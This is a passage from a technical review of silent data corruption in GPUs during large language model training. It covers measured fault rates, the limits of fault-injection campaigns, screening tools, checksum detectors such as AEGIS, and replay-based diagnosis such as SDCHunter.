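### How often silent corruption occurs

Lei and colleagues provide the clearest rate. Their detector, AEGIS, checks selected calculations while training continues. Over 3.5 × 10⁷ GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. In failures per billion hours (FIT), the rate is

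18 / (3.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 5.14 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour, or about 514 FIT

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have a detected incident every 194 hours, or about eight days. Because this estimate is based on only 18 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 810 FIT. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because some GPUs caused more than one incident.

The rate may also have fallen during the study, with 13 incidents in the first half and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs, which is reasonable, but a constant rate would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. A falling rate would be consistent with the finding that individual GPUs get worse with age, since a GPU that has been removed from the cluster can't cause any more incidents there.

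Only three of the 18 incidents showed up as training failures, such as a NaN in the loss. Without AEGIS, the operators would probably have missed most of the others. Every incident came from a lasting fault that the researchers could reproduce on the same GPU, though the errors recurred at intervals ranging from seconds to days. One GPU passed all its offline tests after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

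AEGIS compares two results that should agree, so it can also catch one-off errors. The absence of transient faults among the 18 incidents is therefore informative, but the sample is small enough that they could still account for up to about 15 per cent of detected incidents. In ground-based GPUs with ECC, the random particle strikes that so many campaigns imitate appear to be the rarer problem. The balance could be quite different in orbit or in a device with unprotected memory.

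The 514 FIT figure includes only the faults AEGIS detected. AEGIS checked only a sample of some operations to save time, and it did not cover operations outside the main body of the transformer. Lei and colleagues looked for missed faults by repeating whole training jobs and investigating unexplained crashes, and found one more faulty GPU. AEGIS also gave 21 weaker warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, but six came from a single GPU whose suspected fault no offline test could reproduce.

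Meta reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation and similar disturbances. This is a share of devices with no time period given, so it can't be converted into FIT. ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs would be a similar share, 1.3 per thousand, if they all came from a single group of 10,000, but the study doesn't report whether they did.

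Published reports from training runs suggest a similar order of magnitude. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says the run used 16,384 GPUs, which gives a rate of about 280 FIT. At ByteDance's rate, the same run would have had about 11 detected incidents, but only about two visible failures. With counts this small, we can't tell whether Meta's GPUs were less reliable or its engineers were better at identifying the cause. Google estimated one incident every week or two while training its Gemini models on TPUs. Nearly all the public evidence comes from these few companies, and they rarely publish the number and age of their chips.

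### Field findings against campaign assumptions

| | Common assumption in campaigns | What happened in service |
|---|---|---|
| When a fault causes errors | At random, whatever the data | Only in certain operations and, on some GPUs, certain ranges of input, and then partly by chance (Zheng and colleagues, Lei and colleagues) |
| Recurrence | One transient fault per run | All 18 incidents came from lasting faults (Lei and colleagues) |
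| Rate over time | Constant | Bursts of errors (Ma and colleagues), and usually a rising rate on a defective GPU (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Shape of the error | One flipped bit in one value | Repeating groups of four wrong values on one GPU, one flipped bit on another (Lei and colleagues) |

Few campaigns make all four assumptions. A stuck-at fault in a gate-level simulation lasts for the whole run, and its effects depend on the data. Such a simulation can also reproduce the repeating patterns, but it leaves out defects that get worse and slow circuits that fail only at some temperatures or voltages.

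The field studies suggest that a more realistic software injector would give each simulated defect a list of vulnerable operations, a range of input values that can trigger errors, and a probability of error within that range, which could rise over time. But researchers have measured such ranges on only a handful of GPUs, too few to say how common each kind of defect is.

### Obstacles to injection in a working cluster

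An operator who finds a defective GPU usually can't reproduce the defect in a detailed simulation, because the manufacturer keeps the chip's design secret. Zheng and colleagues could find out which operations failed, but the explanation about electrical resistance came from the manufacturer. Lei and colleagues identified the faulty execution unit, but they would have needed to know its internal design to inject the same fault at the level of logic gates.

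The software also changes constantly. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months of language model training at ByteDance, mostly to change the code or test new settings. Stops and restarts split one job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 runs in ten days. Each new version of an operation may use different circuits or produce different intermediate values. Real defects are sensitive to both, so a campaign's results can go out of date while the model is still in training.

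Injecting faults into the live job would avoid this problem, but the risk is considerable because one corrupted gradient can affect every copy of the model, and the next saved checkpoint may contain the damage. Engineers would also have to distinguish the effects of injected faults from those of natural ones. A separate test job is safer, but it may not reproduce the load, temperature or scale of the live job.

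Measuring a defective GPU can also change how it behaves. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rate fell on two defective GPUs, and NaNs appeared that had not occurred before. They think the extra code changed the timing enough to hide some errors. Injection tools such as NVBitFI also add code to the program. The added code matters little on a healthy GPU, where the only fault is the injected one, but on a GPU with a timing defect it could suppress the errors the defect causes.

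Ma and colleagues may have seen the same effect. One server rarely made errors when they compared its results after every part of a layer, but it gave wrong gradients at every step when they intervened only once per step. They attribute the lower error rate to the chips being used less while the servers exchanged data. The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because the second experiment used a model with twice as many layers and compared the final gradients, which an error anywhere in the calculation can change.

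### Screening

To find faulty chips, operators first run calculations with known answers. Meta's Fleetscanner runs these tests during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover all the company's machines. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel runs no tests but looks for suspicious patterns in software crashes. Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41 per cent.

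Such methods did poorly on ByteDance's defective GPUs. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs that make a program especially vulnerable, did best, finding 37.5 per cent of them. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found 30 per cent, and GPU-Burn, which multiplies matrices for hours, found 20 per cent. Hardware Sentinel found 17.5 per cent. According to Zheng and colleagues, it was too late by the time anything abnormal appeared in a GPU's logs.

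Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines. The manufacturer's tests found only two of them, while AEGIS found all eight. The comparison is a little unfair to the manufacturer because these machines had already passed offline tests before entering the cluster. Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70 per cent for such tests elsewhere at ByteDance. Offline tests are worth running, but passing them doesn't show that a GPU is healthy.

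### Checksums

A checksum tests the calculation that the GPU is actually doing, with its real data. For a matrix product AB, it uses the identity

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies by A, which takes far less work than calculating the product again. Suppose a row of A is (1, 2) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The corresponding row of the product is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a defective circuit produces 23 instead of 22, the totals no longer match.

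Rounding makes this harder. BF16 keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, and these differences can hide a small error. Ma and colleagues found that checksums couldn't reliably detect the errors on their defective servers, and concluded that repeating calculations might be the best option. Tensor cores add up BF16 products in FP32, so Lei and colleagues' AEGIS calculates its checksum from these more precise sums, before the GPU rounds them.

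AEGIS also checks attention. In the backward pass, the GPU calculates dV = PᵀdO, where P holds the attention weights, dO is the incoming gradient, and dV is the gradient for the layer's "values". Each row of P adds up to 1, so each column of dV must have the same total as the matching column of dO. Comparing these totals takes little compute, and because an error in P usually makes them differ, the check also covers most of the steps that produced P.

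In service, AEGIS found 12 of the 18 incidents by checking work that the GPU was already doing. To save memory, training programs often discard activations after the forward pass and calculate them again in the backward pass. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the two. The checksums and their warnings found the other six incidents, but Lei and colleagues ran the checksums on only a sample of operations, so the totals don't show which method is better. When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation later, while the GPU is waiting for data. The whole system slowed production training by 0.86 per cent.

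### Replaying the failed job

Operators can also repeat work when they see signs of trouble. Google described this approach in *Gemini* (2023), together with tests on idle and standby machines. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system immediately repeated any suspicious training step and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one training step in 6,700. On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours.

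Replay works only if a healthy GPU gives exactly the same answer every time. Normally it doesn't, because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the numbers. In FP32, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculation and communication throughout training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent.

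Zheng and colleagues built a replay system called SDCHunter, which works in two phases:

1. It divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete copies of the model, and gives both halves the same data from the failed job. It compares short signatures of the values that pass between stages of the model. A mismatch identifies a suspicious group of machines, which the operators remove so that training can resume from a checkpoint.
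2. It replays the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time comparing the results of every layer. The first difference leads to the defective GPU.

The first phase needs fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume within an hour. Before this, engineers could spend days or weeks on a defect because it looked like a software bug. In one case, they started the same job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped at different steps in six of the runs and stayed normal in the other four.

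SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs. But it starts only after a problem has been noticed, so it would miss most of the quiet incidents that AEGIS detected.

### Where injection still helps

Injection can show how many faults a detector misses, which field data cannot, because nobody knows how many defects remain undiscovered. Zheng and colleagues tested several detectors in both ways:

| Method | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found |
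|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradients | 25% | 16–17% |
| Limits on the optimiser's averages, from He and colleagues | 50% | 33% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |
| Comparing every intermediate value | 100% | 100% |

SDCHunter's 100 per cent in service means that it found every GPU that ByteDance had confirmed as defective. A defect that escaped every method would not be in the count. The 91 per cent for injected faults is more informative because the researchers knew about every fault, but it applies only to the faults they injected, which changed the inputs or outputs of operations. Comparing every intermediate value finds everything but makes training more than ten times slower.

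Lei and colleagues injected errors to find the smallest ones their checksums could detect. They scaled the errors to each operation instead of flipping random bits, because an error that is obvious in one operation can be smaller than the normal rounding differences in another. They first trained for 500 steps without faults and recorded the typical rounding difference m for each operation. They then added or subtracted errors of size r × m, with r from 0.1 to 100,000, and repeated each setting 100 times.

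At r = 1, where the error is as large as a typical rounding difference, the FP32 checksums detected 98 per cent of the injected faults and the BF16 checksums detected none. The BF16 checksums detected every fault only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. At r = 0.1, the FP32 checksums still detected 80 per cent. A single check would be unlikely to detect such a small error, so each trial may have given the detector several chances.

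Calibrating the injected errors in this way lets engineers compare a detector's sensitivity across operations without knowing how often real faults occur or which bits they flip. The result matched experience in service, where Lei and colleagues never managed to locate a real fault with the BF16 checksums.
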